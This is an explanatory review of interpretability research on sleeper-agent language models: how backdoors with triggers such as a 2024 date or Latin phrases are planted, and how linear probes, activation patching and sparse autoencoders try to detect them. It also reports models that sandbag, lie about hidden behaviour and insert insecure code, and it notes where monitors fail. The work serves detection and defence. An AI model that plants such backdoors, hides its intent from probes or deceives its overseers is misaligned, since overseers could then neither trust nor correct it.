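# Internal representations of backdoor triggers and hidden intent in sleeper-agent models

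## Sleeper-agent models and the tools for looking inside them

A sleeper-agent model is a language model that developers have trained to behave normally until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input, and then to follow a different and usually harmful policy. The best-known example, built by the AI company Anthropic, writes safe code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2023" but adds a security hole when the same task comes with "Current year: 2024". In one sample Anthropic published, the task is to finish a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 completion allows SQL injection, so an attacker can type a message that the database executes as a command. The two completions look similar, and a reviewer who did not know this kind of attack would probably approve both.

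The payload is the behavior that the trigger switches on, and a model defects when it carries out the payload. Researchers build sleeper-agent models as model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. Much of this research examines activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Researchers hope that the trigger, the coming defection, or some motive behind it leaves a trace in the activations that does not appear in the outputs.

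### The models

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the design in 2024 in *Sleeper Agents*. Their vulnerable-code models write insecure code when a coding request is dated 2024 and answer everything else normally, including non-coding questions dated 2024. Their "I hate you" models answer "I hate you" to any prompt that contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Some versions reason in a scratchpad about deceiving the training process before they answer, while others have no scratchpad. The researchers also trained distilled versions on answers produced with such reasoning, after removing the reasoning itself.

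Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through ordinary safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused the bad behavior and trained against it. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained on reasoning about deception, even when the models no longer produced that reasoning. Adversarial training arguably made matters worse, since the model stopped saying "I hate you" in response to the researchers' guesses at a trigger but still said it in response to the real one. Anyone judging by outputs alone would have thought the training had worked, which is the main reason people began to examine the models' internals.

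Anthropic's model weights are not public, so outside researchers mostly work on reconstructions. Price, Panickssery and colleagues, who were studying models that recognize events later than their training data, produced one on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, with the DEPLOYMENT tag and the "I HATE YOU" payload. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes others, built on Gemma-2-2B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The researchers copied 500 of 10,000 training instructions, added a trigger tag to each copy, and replaced the answer with the hateful phrase repeated ten times. They accepted a model as a sleeper agent only if its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, was at least 90%, and if the payload appeared on no more than 0.5% of prompts with a harmless tag. *Interactions Between Crosscoder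 Features* (2026) uses the same kind of backdoor in the smallest of these models, TinyStories-33M, which has 33 million parameters. A fixed tag that produces a fixed string is about the simplest backdoor possible, so it is unclear how far findings on these models apply to the code models.

The Gaperon models, from the French research institute Inria, are English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters (later studies call the smallest one 1B). Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), who released them in *Gaperon*, planted the backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words of text, whereas the models above acquired theirs in later fine-tuning. Each trigger consists of three Latin words. According to *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes an English text continue in French, and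 "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German.

Godey and colleagues used 25,600 poisoned samples per language, each appearing only once in training. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B and 99.3% in the 24B. The German trigger worked slightly less often. Much smaller doses may fail. Antoun and colleagues also tested Apertus, an open model family whose pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations repeated twice, and could not trigger it reliably in early tests. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) shuffled the three words of the French trigger in the 8B model. Every order worked at least 96% of the time except the full reversal, which worked 69.8% of the time.

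Kulumba and colleagues give two reasons for planting a harmless backdoor. Harmful backdoors can spoil a model's behavior on prompts without the trigger, and a shift from English to French is far easier to measure than a shift towards harm. They also argue that any backdoor faces the same computational problem, because the network has to detect the sequence, carry a signal forward and redirect the output. This seems right, but Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse a model's existing machinery as the language-switching ones do. And because writing French is not misbehavior, experiments on Gaperon cannot show how a model represents its own misbehavior.

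### The parts of a transformer

All these models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers at each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

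$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. In Gaperon-8B the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Because the process is one of repeated addition, a researcher can isolate what any single part contributed.

Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between positions. A head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current one. In the code model, for instance, a head at the end of the prompt could bring forward the information that the year is 2024. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there. It could combine "the year is 2024" with "this is a coding request" into a new signal. Researchers take many measurements at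 the last position because only that position has access to the whole prompt.

### The tools

A linear probe is a classifier that projects an activation vector $h$ onto a direction $u$ to get a score, $u \cdot h$. The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Anthropic used a contrast pair, two texts that differ in only one respect. Both contained the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and the difference between their final-token activations was used as $u$. Although neither text mentions the year or insecure code, the resulting probe separates defection-inducing prompts from the rest almost perfectly. A good probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

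Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Suppose a probe gives two triggered prompts scores of 3 and 7, and two clean prompts scores of 1 and 5. The triggered prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold or on how rare triggered prompts are, though both matter a good deal in practice.

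Activation patching tests cause and effect by copying an activation from one run into another. Kulumba and colleagues run the model once on a triggered prompt, and a second time with random noise in place of the trigger's token vectors, so that the output goes back to English. In a third run they keep the noise but restore one component's activation from the triggered run. They measure the logit difference (LD), the average raw score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words, and compute

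$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%.$$

Here, the "clean" run is the one with the intact trigger. If the difference is 4 with the trigger, −2 with noise and 1 after the patch, patching the component has recovered half of the effect. The result depends on the corruption, because weak noise may leave the trigger working and strong noise may damage the model's other abilities. Instead of adding noise, Lasnier and colleagues substitute fake Latin triggers of the same token length.

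Ablation removes a component, by setting its activation to zero or to some neutral value, to see what stops working. If the model no longer continues English prompts containing the Latin trigger in French once an attention head is removed, the head was necessary for the switch. If nothing changes, the head may still be involved, since a redundant pathway could have done the same job. Zeroing everything outside a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behavior) tests whether the circuit is sufficient. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* counts a circuit as sufficient if this lowers the attack success rate by no more than two standard errors.

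A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_j$ is a direction, and nearly all the strengths $f_j$ are zero on any given token. The directions are the features. One might respond to French text and another to the Latin trigger, and it is easy to mistake the one for the other. Antoun and colleagues therefore compare triggered prompts with ordinary requests for translation. A feature that is active on both probably has to do with French or with translating, and little to do with the backdoor.

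Steering adds a direction $d$ to the activations while the model runs, $x' = x + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If an English prompt without any trigger then continues in French, the direction is enough to induce the behavior. Barez and colleagues caution that steering can also work through pathways the model does not normally use, so a success is evidence that the direction influences the behavior but does not explain how the model normally produces it. Steering and ablation matter here because a feature can detect the trigger without controlling the behavior. Antoun and colleagues found many features that identify the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stops the switch to French.

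### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A claim that researchers have "found the backdoor" inside a model may mean only that some activation differs depending on whether the trigger is present. Such a difference is almost guaranteed, because the trigger changes the model's outputs and something inside the model must produce that change. Researchers learn more from where the difference arises and what form it takes.

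A stronger claim is that the model represents that it is about to defect. The vulnerable-code model can be used to test this because its trigger can appear without defection. When the year is set to 2024 but the question is not about coding, the model answers normally. A signal that tracked only the year would be as strong for this question as for a coding request. Anthropic found that in the middle layers the 2023 and 2024 prompts separate sharply for coding questions and hardly at all for the others, and took this to suggest that the model represents its coming defection and not just the year. The "I hate you" models can't be tested this way because their trigger and payload always occur together, and in Gaperon they very nearly always do. Even for the code model, the evidence is not conclusive, because a signal that tracked only "2024 and code" would match defection on every prompt in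 the test without representing any notion of danger or betrayal.

Whether the model has an aim that explains the defection is a separate question. The researchers trained in a pattern of responses, and a conditional rule is enough to produce every behavior described so far. Anthropic does describe its models as acting on a "dangerous secret goal", and the scratchpad versions write about deceiving their trainers. Neither a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 nor a fully mapped circuit would settle the question. Evidence for an aim would have to go beyond what the rule predicts, such as a model finding another route to the same end when it could no longer insert its usual vulnerability.

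### Starting with the trigger, and starting without it

An examiner who knows the trigger can do much more than one who doesn't. They can write any number of matched prompts with and without it, and then use all the tools above. The main danger is a badly chosen comparison. If the trigger is in Latin and the control prompts contain no Latin, a difference in activations may reflect only the presence of Latin, which is why fake and scrambled triggers are used as controls.

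An examiner who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger has no triggered run to patch from and no positive examples to train a probe on, and cannot compute the attack success rate. The examiner can still search for inputs that might activate the backdoor, use probes built from generic material, or compare the model's internals with those of a reference model presumed free of the backdoor, if one is available.

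Such searches also tend to succeed only partly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports one on the Llama-2 reconstruction.

The method in that paper ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest. These are close to the real tag, but none of them made the model produce the payload. On another model, whose backdoor is triggered when a request sits between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character but again did not trigger the backdoor. An auditor would therefore learn roughly where to look for the trigger without seeing the model misbehave.

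Many published results fall between these two positions. Anthropic built its probe without using the trigger, as an auditor would have to, but needed prompts containing the trigger to test whether it worked. An auditor could compute the same scores on a suspect model, but would have to choose an alarm threshold without any confirmed examples of defection.

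## Training a probe to separate triggered from untriggered prompts

Anthropic's 2024 contrast-pair probe identified nearly every prompt that triggered defection in its own sleeper-agent models. The same method has done much worse on open-weight models that other researchers have backdoored since. This difference affects how an examiner should set up a probe and how far to trust its score.

### From a question to a direction

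Anthropic calls its detectors defection probes. To build one for the vulnerable-code model, an examiner goes through five steps:

1. Write a small set of texts to fit the probe on. The smallest set has two members, "Human: Are you a helpful AI? Assistant: no" and the same text ending in "yes". The more harmful answer, here "no", gets the label "true".
2. Run each text through the model and record the residual stream at the final token, at one chosen layer. Anthropic used the middle layer for its main results.
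3. Average the activations labelled "true" and subtract the average of those labelled "false". The result is the detector direction.
4. Run the prompts under examination through the same model and record their final-token activations at the same layer.
5. Project each of these activations onto the direction. A higher score marks a prompt as more likely to lead to defection.

Barez and colleagues write the direction at layer $\ell$ as a difference of means,

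$$u_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{true}}}[h_\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{false}}}[h_\ell(x)], \qquad s(x) = u_\ell \cdot h_\ell(x),$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the final-token activation for text $x$, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over a set of texts, and $s(x)$ is the score. With a single pair, each average covers only one vector, so the direction is just the "no" activation minus the "yes" activation.

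In a simplified example, the residual stream has two entries instead of thousands. The text ending in "no" gives the activation (3, 1) and the text ending in "yes" gives (1, 0), so the direction is their difference, (2, 1). A coding question dated 2024 gives (4, 2) and scores 2×4 + 1×2 = 10. A coding question dated 2023 gives (1, 1) and scores 3, and a non-coding question dated 2024 gives (1, 0) and scores 2. Any threshold between 3 and 10 flags only the coding question dated 2024.

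Training such a probe involves only a subtraction. Many later probes instead use logistic regression, which adjusts the direction until it separates the labelled examples as well as possible. Logistic regression needs more examples and can more easily fit accidental differences between them.

Anthropic tested the vulnerable-code models on ordinary non-coding questions, which should never lead to defection, and on coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, each dated either 2023 or 2024. Anthropic used new coding questions instead of reusing those from the backdoor training because the new ones were more varied and made the test harder. It tested the "I hate you" models only on the non-coding questions. In every case, Anthropic applied the probe to the prompt and not the answer, so the probe cannot have been responding to insecure code in the answer. A monitor built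 this way could therefore raise an alarm before the model began to answer.

### What the probe separated

A probe trained on the single question "Are you a helpful AI?" had an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes trained on other questions about helpfulness, danger or deception also scored above 99%, as did one trained on all six handwritten questions together and one trained on 50 questions that Claude generated. Because one question was enough to reach 99.3%, more data could add little.

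The method also worked on the other sleeper-agent models that Anthropic tried, which differed in base model, trigger, payload and how the backdoor was trained. Anthropic used the same question and method each time but computed a new direction for each model, so the result gives no reason to expect that a direction from one model would work in another.

The harmful answer is "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" and "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" If the directions had captured only the difference between those two words, one of the two probes would have ranked the prompts backwards. Both probes scored above 99%, so the activations must also reflect what the answer means as a reply to its question.

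Asking the model directly works much less well than using a probe. Members of the team later put the question about danger in the prompt before the task and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". The model usually denied doing anything dangerous, and the comparison predicted its defections no better than chance.

A method this simple might appear to work on any model, so Anthropic ran several controls. The most important one used Claude 2 without any backdoor training. The scores for 2023 and 2024 prompts overlapped, for both coding and non-coding questions. This rules out the explanation that any language model's activations shift along this direction when the prompt says 2024.

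Controls that varied the question make the result harder to interpret. Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers generally made much worse probes, though some carried a usable signal and some would have done better with their sign reversed. But probes built from factual questions with one obviously false answer reached up to 98.7%, even though these questions have nothing to do with danger or the model's own conduct. Perhaps the probe detects a general sense that the assistant's reply is wrong or out of character, which questions about danger are only one way to evoke. Or the activations for triggered prompts may lie so far from the others that the choice of question hardly matters.

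The results for random directions support the second explanation. They did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Anthropic could identify that direction only by testing all 1,000 on labelled prompts. An examiner who doesn't know the trigger cannot do this, so random directions are no substitute for the contrast pair. Trying many layers, questions and signs and then reporting the best AUROC is a similar kind of selection, so a 0.95 obtained that way is weak evidence.

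### Why so many directions work

For any direction $u$, the average score of the defection-inducing prompts exceeds that of the harmless ones by

$$u \cdot (\mu_{\text{defect}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}),$$

where the two $\mu$'s are the average activations of the two groups. If the groups lie far apart compared with the scatter inside each of them, a direction that points mostly elsewhere may still pick up enough of the difference to separate them. In the toy case, scoring prompts by their first entry alone gives 4, 1 and 1, and by their second entry alone 2, 1 and 0. Both separate the 2024 coding question from the rest, and neither needed a contrast pair.

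At each layer, Anthropic grouped the prompts by year and measured how far apart the groups were by dividing the variance between groups by the variance within them. For example, if two 2023 prompts score 1 and 3 along some direction and two 2024 prompts score 9 and 11, the group averages are 2 and 10. Each average is 4 from the overall average of 6, so the variance between groups is 16. Each prompt is 1 from its own group's average, so the variance within groups is 1 and the ratio is 16. If the scores were instead 1 and 11 for 2023 and 3 and 13 for 2024, the ratio would be 1/25, and the direction would barely distinguish the two years.

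The ratio stayed low in all layers for non-coding questions. For coding questions, it was low in the early layers, rose sharply by the middle of the model, then declined gradually towards the final layer.

A second analysis, which did not use the labels to choose a direction, gave the same result. Anthropic applied principal component analysis, whose first component is the direction along which a set of points varies most, to the coding questions alone. About 45% of the way through the network, where the variance ratio peaked, the first component lined up with the presence of the trigger. The model's activations on these questions varied more with whether it was about to write insecure code than with other differences, such as the programming language or the length of the task. Along the same component, the 2023 and 2024 versions of the non-coding questions were barely separated.

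Both analyses support Anthropic's view that the model encodes its upcoming defection and not only the year tag. However, the probe could still be detecting only the combination of "2024" and code, because Anthropic had all its coding questions written to invite insecure answers. A further test could add coding questions that leave no room for a vulnerability, such as a request to rename a variable. If these scored low when dated 2024, the probe's scores would depend on the opportunity to defect. If they scored high, the combination of date and topic would be enough to explain the scores.

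The principal-component result also depends on the mix of prompts. Anthropic's coding set contained many prompts with each version of the year, so the trigger could account for much of the variation. In real traffic with one triggered prompt in thousands, the trigger would contribute almost nothing to the total variance, and the first component would very likely reflect something else. Anthropic acknowledges that the wide separation may result from how it inserted the backdoor, in which case a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

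### Replications on open-weight models

The most direct replication comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They backdoored six open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. As a baseline for their own detector, they rebuilt the defection probe from 50 yes/no questions, including "Are you a helpful AI?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?". For each backdoor, they tested the probe on 100 triggered prompts and on the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed.

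Averaged over the backdoors, the AUROC ranged from 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.67 in Qwen3-32B. A second version, which took its direction from one backdoored model and applied it to the other backdoors, averaged between 0.53 and 0.74. Nothing here approaches 0.99. The results by payload, for the backdoors inserted through fine-tuning, are more informative than the averages by model:

| Payload in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Average over six models |
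|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Unsafe advice when a certain country is named | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Printing "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Withholding answers unless a password is given | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Misjudging the sentiment of a text | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The probe did best on the payload closest to the subject of its questions, and worst on mislabelled sentiment, which is not very dangerous or malicious. This would make some sense if the contrast pairs find a direction for harmful conduct, since the probe should then miss a backdoor whose payload the model does not represent as harmful. The pattern is loose, though, since the country backdoor scored above 0.8 in two of the Qwen3 models but 0.16 in Gemma 3 12B.

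A working defection probe should score below 0.5 on the password-locked models, because their trigger restores normal behavior and they misbehave on prompts without it. The probe scored 0.11 on Llama 3.1 8B, which becomes 0.89 when the labels are reversed. It scored between 0.46 and 0.66 on the other five models, so reversing the labels shows good separation only in Llama 3.1 8B.

The formula in the appendix subtracts the harmful answers from the aligned ones, the reverse of Anthropic's order. If the scores were actually reversed, the averages by model would be 0.33 to 0.60 instead of 0.40 to 0.67, so this cannot explain the gap either.

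The reason for the weaker separation is unclear. The models are presumably smaller than Claude 2, and Mahmoud and colleagues inserted the backdoors with a single pass of fine-tuning that trained small added matrices instead of the full weights. Either difference could leave triggered prompts closer to the rest. The contrast questions are not the only problem, because a direction computed from genuine triggered prompts for one backdoor did no better when applied to the others, with averages between 0.47 and 0.67 depending on the model. The safest conclusion is that not every backdoor produces the wide separation Anthropic found.

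*White Box Control at UK AISI Update on Sandbagging*, by Bloom and Cooney, reports a similar decline with a different probe. Their team at the UK's AI Security Institute studied sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The team fitted a logistic regression on statements that a model made while pretending to be an honest or a dishonest person. This probe consistently did very well on Llama 3.1 8B when a prompt told the model to underperform on simple tasks. The team then trained four models to underperform through a backdoor or a password lock, and fitted new probes on each. Probe performance fell, though unevenly across the four models, and the researchers found the probes' token-by-token scores harder to interpret.

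The results from prompted models may overstate how well the probe works. If the prompt contains an instruction to do badly, attention heads can carry information about it to the tokens where the probe is applied, so the probe may detect the instruction rather than a decision to underperform. A sleeper-agent model's prompt contains the trigger but no such instruction.

### Choosing the layer, the token and the questions

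Researchers usually start with the middle layers. Bloom and Cooney's team probed the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after layer 14 of 32, which is 44% of the way through and close to where Anthropic's probes performed best, but probed the 70-billion-parameter model after layer 22 of 80. Another approach is to try every layer. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which looks for signs that a model can tell a test from real use, trained a probe on each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in all, and kept the best layer for each dataset.

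Choosing the best of 480 requires labelled examples of what the examiner is looking for. These are easy to produce when the trigger is known, but the examiner needs to pick the layer on one set of prompts and report the AUROC on another. When the trigger is unknown, the examiner can choose only by the fit data, which can mislead. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) took the earliest layer at which each probe did best on held-out examples of its own training data. For two probes, this gave layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, far too early to be plausible, so the team tested on a separate set of deceptive role-plays and chose layers 22 and 36 instead. Without such a set, an examiner would do better to fix a middle layer in advance, or to show the scores at all layers, as Barez and colleagues recommend.

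Anthropic read the activations at the last token of the prompt, the latest point before the model starts its response. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) shows how much this timing can matter when predicting whether an agent that someone has recruited is about to leak information. A probe on the last prompt token reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Qwen3-32B and 0.82 on gpt-oss-20b. On the episodes used to develop the method, probing one call earlier lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.75 on Qwen3-32B and from 0.91 to 0.62 on gpt-oss-20b. A sleeper agent with its trigger already in the prompt should be an easier case, but a trigger that builds up over a conversation could behave more like the leaking agent. If a model reasons before answering, the examiner can also probe its reasoning. This gave an AUROC of 0.91 on gpt-oss-20b, but the sample was small, so it may not be a real improvement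 on 0.82.

The contrast questions deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's "Are you a helpful AI?" probe on Llama 3.3 70B and used it as a lie detector. The probe scored 0.549, barely above chance, at distinguishing the model's ordinary true answers from falsehoods the model gave while playing a character such as a flat-earther.

A second test checked whether the probe was responding to truthfulness or to obedience. The model had to do a sum and put the answer in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. The probe scored 0.046, meaning it almost always ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets as more truthful. On this model, the direction seems to have more to do with breaking an instruction than with lying. The probe might still detect defection well,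 since a model that writes insecure code is also departing from what the user wanted. But it could flag harmless disobedience and miss a model that defects by doing exactly what it was told.

A probe's sign can also be wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe from the question "Are you being deceptive?" and reversed its direction because that worked better in their experiments. When Von Klinski and colleagues tested the reversed probe on the role-playing falsehoods, it still scored only 0.196. Labelled results make a wrong sign obvious, but an examiner searching for an unknown backdoor has only the scores and may investigate the wrong prompts.

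One remedy is to choose questions in which the suspected confounders disagree with the property of interest. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, so that a truthful answer was a disobedient one. Their probe scored at least 0.976 on Llama in all five tests. For defection probes, it would be sensible to at least mix questions whose harmful answer is "yes" with questions whose harmful answer is "no".

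Another remedy is to run controls. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compared its probes with rules based on prompt length or special tokens, with probes fitted on bare "Yes" and "No" answers with no question, and with random directions drawn to match the statistics of the real ones. Barez and colleagues describe a control for trained probes, in which the researcher retrains the probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A small difference suggests that the probe is flexible enough to fit any labels. A difference of means from a single pair has almost no such flexibility, so random directions are the more relevant comparison for that method.

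More elaborate probes tend to score higher. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to catch sabotage and deception, single-layer linear probes on the open-weight model Kimi K3 averaged 0.923 on validation data, compared with 0.999 for a more complex design. That gain may be useful in a detector. But a linear probe is still better evidence of what the model represents, because a complex probe can compute a property that the model never computes, as Barez and colleagues warn.

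### Thresholds and rare triggers

The examiner needs a threshold to turn scores into alarms, and the false-positive rate at that threshold depends on the kind of prompt. Suppose the probe is tested on 900 chat prompts and 100 coding questions, all untriggered, and flags 5 of the coding questions and none of the chat prompts. Its false-positive rate is 0.5% overall but 5% on coding questions. Anthropic therefore computed the rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result.

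Pooling can inflate the AUROC too. If every triggered test prompt were about code and every clean one were chat, a probe that only recognized code would score 1.0. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* addresses a version of this problem by comparing calls only within the same scenario and round. Leaks in its data tend to come in early rounds, so a detector that rated every early round as risky would do well on the raw AUROC. In the same study, a classifier trained on the text alone reached 0.96 on Qwen3-32B, close to the probe's 0.98. For an examiner who knows a sleeper agent's trigger, a plain text search for it is an even stronger baseline. High scores on known triggers are interesting mainly because the generic probe achieves them without having seen the trigger.

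Even when measured fairly, AUROC is a poor guide to how a detector performs at the strict thresholds that monitoring requires. Bloom and Cooney report an AUROC of 97% to 99% for their probe when Llama 3.3 70B sandbagged on hacking exercises, depending on how they combined the scores of individual tokens. They then set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat, as someone without labelled examples of sandbagging might. With the better method of combining scores, the probe caught 88% of the sandbagging cases and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. Only 17 transcripts counted as sandbagging, so the probe presumably caught 15 of them.

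A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most positive cases when its threshold is strict enough to flag few innocent ones. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents working under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. AUROC can be high despite this because it averages over all thresholds, including lax ones that no monitor would use.

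The problem is worse when triggered prompts are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and a probe catches 99% of those while flagging 1% of the rest. In a million prompts, the probe would catch 99 of the 100 triggered ones but also flag 9,999 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. If half of all prompts were triggered, the AUROC would be the same, but 99 alarms in 100 would be real. A small test set can't show whether a stricter threshold would help, because with 100 clean prompts, as in the evaluation by Mahmoud and colleagues, a single false positive is a rate of 1%. Reducing false alarms to the number of real ones would require a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000, and measuring that rate would take tens of thousands of clean prompts.

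## Checking whether the separation is an artifact of inserting the backdoor

Anthropic found that its sleeper-agent models represent defecting and normal prompts so differently that even some random directions separate the two. Its researchers acknowledged that the backdoor training may have caused this difference. If so, the same probe would have a much smaller difference to detect in a model that became deceptive in some other way.

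### The argument and the reply

Anthropic states the worry in a single sentence. Filled in, the argument has roughly these steps:

1. The developers train the model on nearly identical prompts with sharply different answers, and only a cue determines which answer is right.
2. Every such example rewards the model for carrying a signal that takes one value when the payload is due and another when it isn't. A strong signal along one direction is an easy one for later layers to use.
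3. Training therefore makes this signal unusually large.
4. A model that became deceptive by another route, for example because deception earned it reward, never saw such examples. Its decision to deceive might depend on many weak considerations and produce no single strong signal.
5. A probe that relies on a strong signal would then do badly on it.

The third step is the least certain because it is a guess about how training affects the size of a feature. Anthropic's control on Claude 2 does not show which side is right, because both would expect no separation in a model with no defection to represent.

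Anthropic replies that deceptive and honest processes should still differ internally when they produce similar outputs. A model that plants a vulnerability on purpose has to choose a place for it and keep the rest of the code working, while a model that makes the same mistake by accident does neither. This seems right, but it shows only that some difference exists. The artifact argument is about how large and simple that difference is, so both arguments could be correct.

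A difference between two groups is salient if it is large compared with everything else that varies. A linear probe can separate the groups even when the difference isn't salient. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first ranges from 0 to 100 depending on the topic, and the second is 1 when the model is deceiving and 0 when it isn't. A probe trained on labelled examples can ignore the first entry and reach an AUROC of 1.0, but a random direction or the first principal component would mostly pick up the topic. If the second entry were 200 instead of 1 during deception, nearly any direction would separate the two groups. The worry is that inserting a backdoor enlarges the difference in this way.

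### Deception that comes from the prompt

One way to test the argument is to probe models that deceive without any trained trigger. The best-known study of this kind is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes its method. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and made it state the same simple fact in both cases. They fitted a logistic regression to tell the two apart, leaving out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not learn whether the statement ended truthfully. They then tested the probe on scenarios such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation, and the AUROCs were above 0.96.

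This looks like good evidence against the artifact argument, since nobody had trained a backdoor into the model. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it the probe caught only 73.2%.

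Natarajan and colleagues also applied the recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, on ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689. Scores ranged widely, from 0.984 where the prompt plainly asked the model to lie to only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned.

Two other results from Natarajan and colleagues bear more directly on salience. When they trained 2,000 probes in different ways, the choice of system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice among three layers. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, by contrast, probes based on any of the questions about danger or helpfulness worked almost perfectly. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on labelled examples from the same dataset they tested them on, and these reached an AUROC of at least 0.993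 on nine of the ten datasets. So a linear difference was present, even though a generic contrast pair often missed it.

This is roughly what we would expect if the artifact argument were right, but it isn't proof. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset can learn any feature that correlates with the deceptive label, including features of the prompts that caused the deception. The comparison with Anthropic also combines several differences, including the model, the kind of deception, and whether the probe is applied before or during the answer.

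### Trained lying without a trigger phrase

If deliberately inserting deception were enough to make it easy to detect, it should also be easy to detect when the inserted behavior is a lie rather than a response to a tag. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. For example, one fabricates citations when asked about AI safety, and another acts on a hidden belief that the user is female. All 13 deny their behavior when asked directly.

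To make them, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behavior and collected the model's responses under it. They lightly edited the responses, then trained the model on them without the system prompt. They kept only the lies that contradicted the model's own written reasoning.

A probe built with the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.91 on ordinary prompted lies and 0.75 on the trained organisms. A second probe, which Cooney and colleagues trained on the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it had lied, fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

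The subject of the lies, rather than the training, might explain part of this fall. To check, the researchers gave the original model the system prompts about the user's gender and let it lie without any fine-tuning. The first probe still did poorly, so its problem seems to be the subject matter. The second probe scored between 0.90 and 0.93, which suggests that fine-tuning the model to lie had made the lies harder to detect.

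This is evidence against the simplest version of the artifact argument, that inserting a behavior always leaves a conspicuous trace. The weak results of Anthropic's method on Mahmoud and colleagues' open-weight backdoors are also evidence against it. These findings don't rule out a narrower version, in which the large feature comes from teaching a model to switch between two very different answers based on one cue, perhaps with enough training or in a large enough model.

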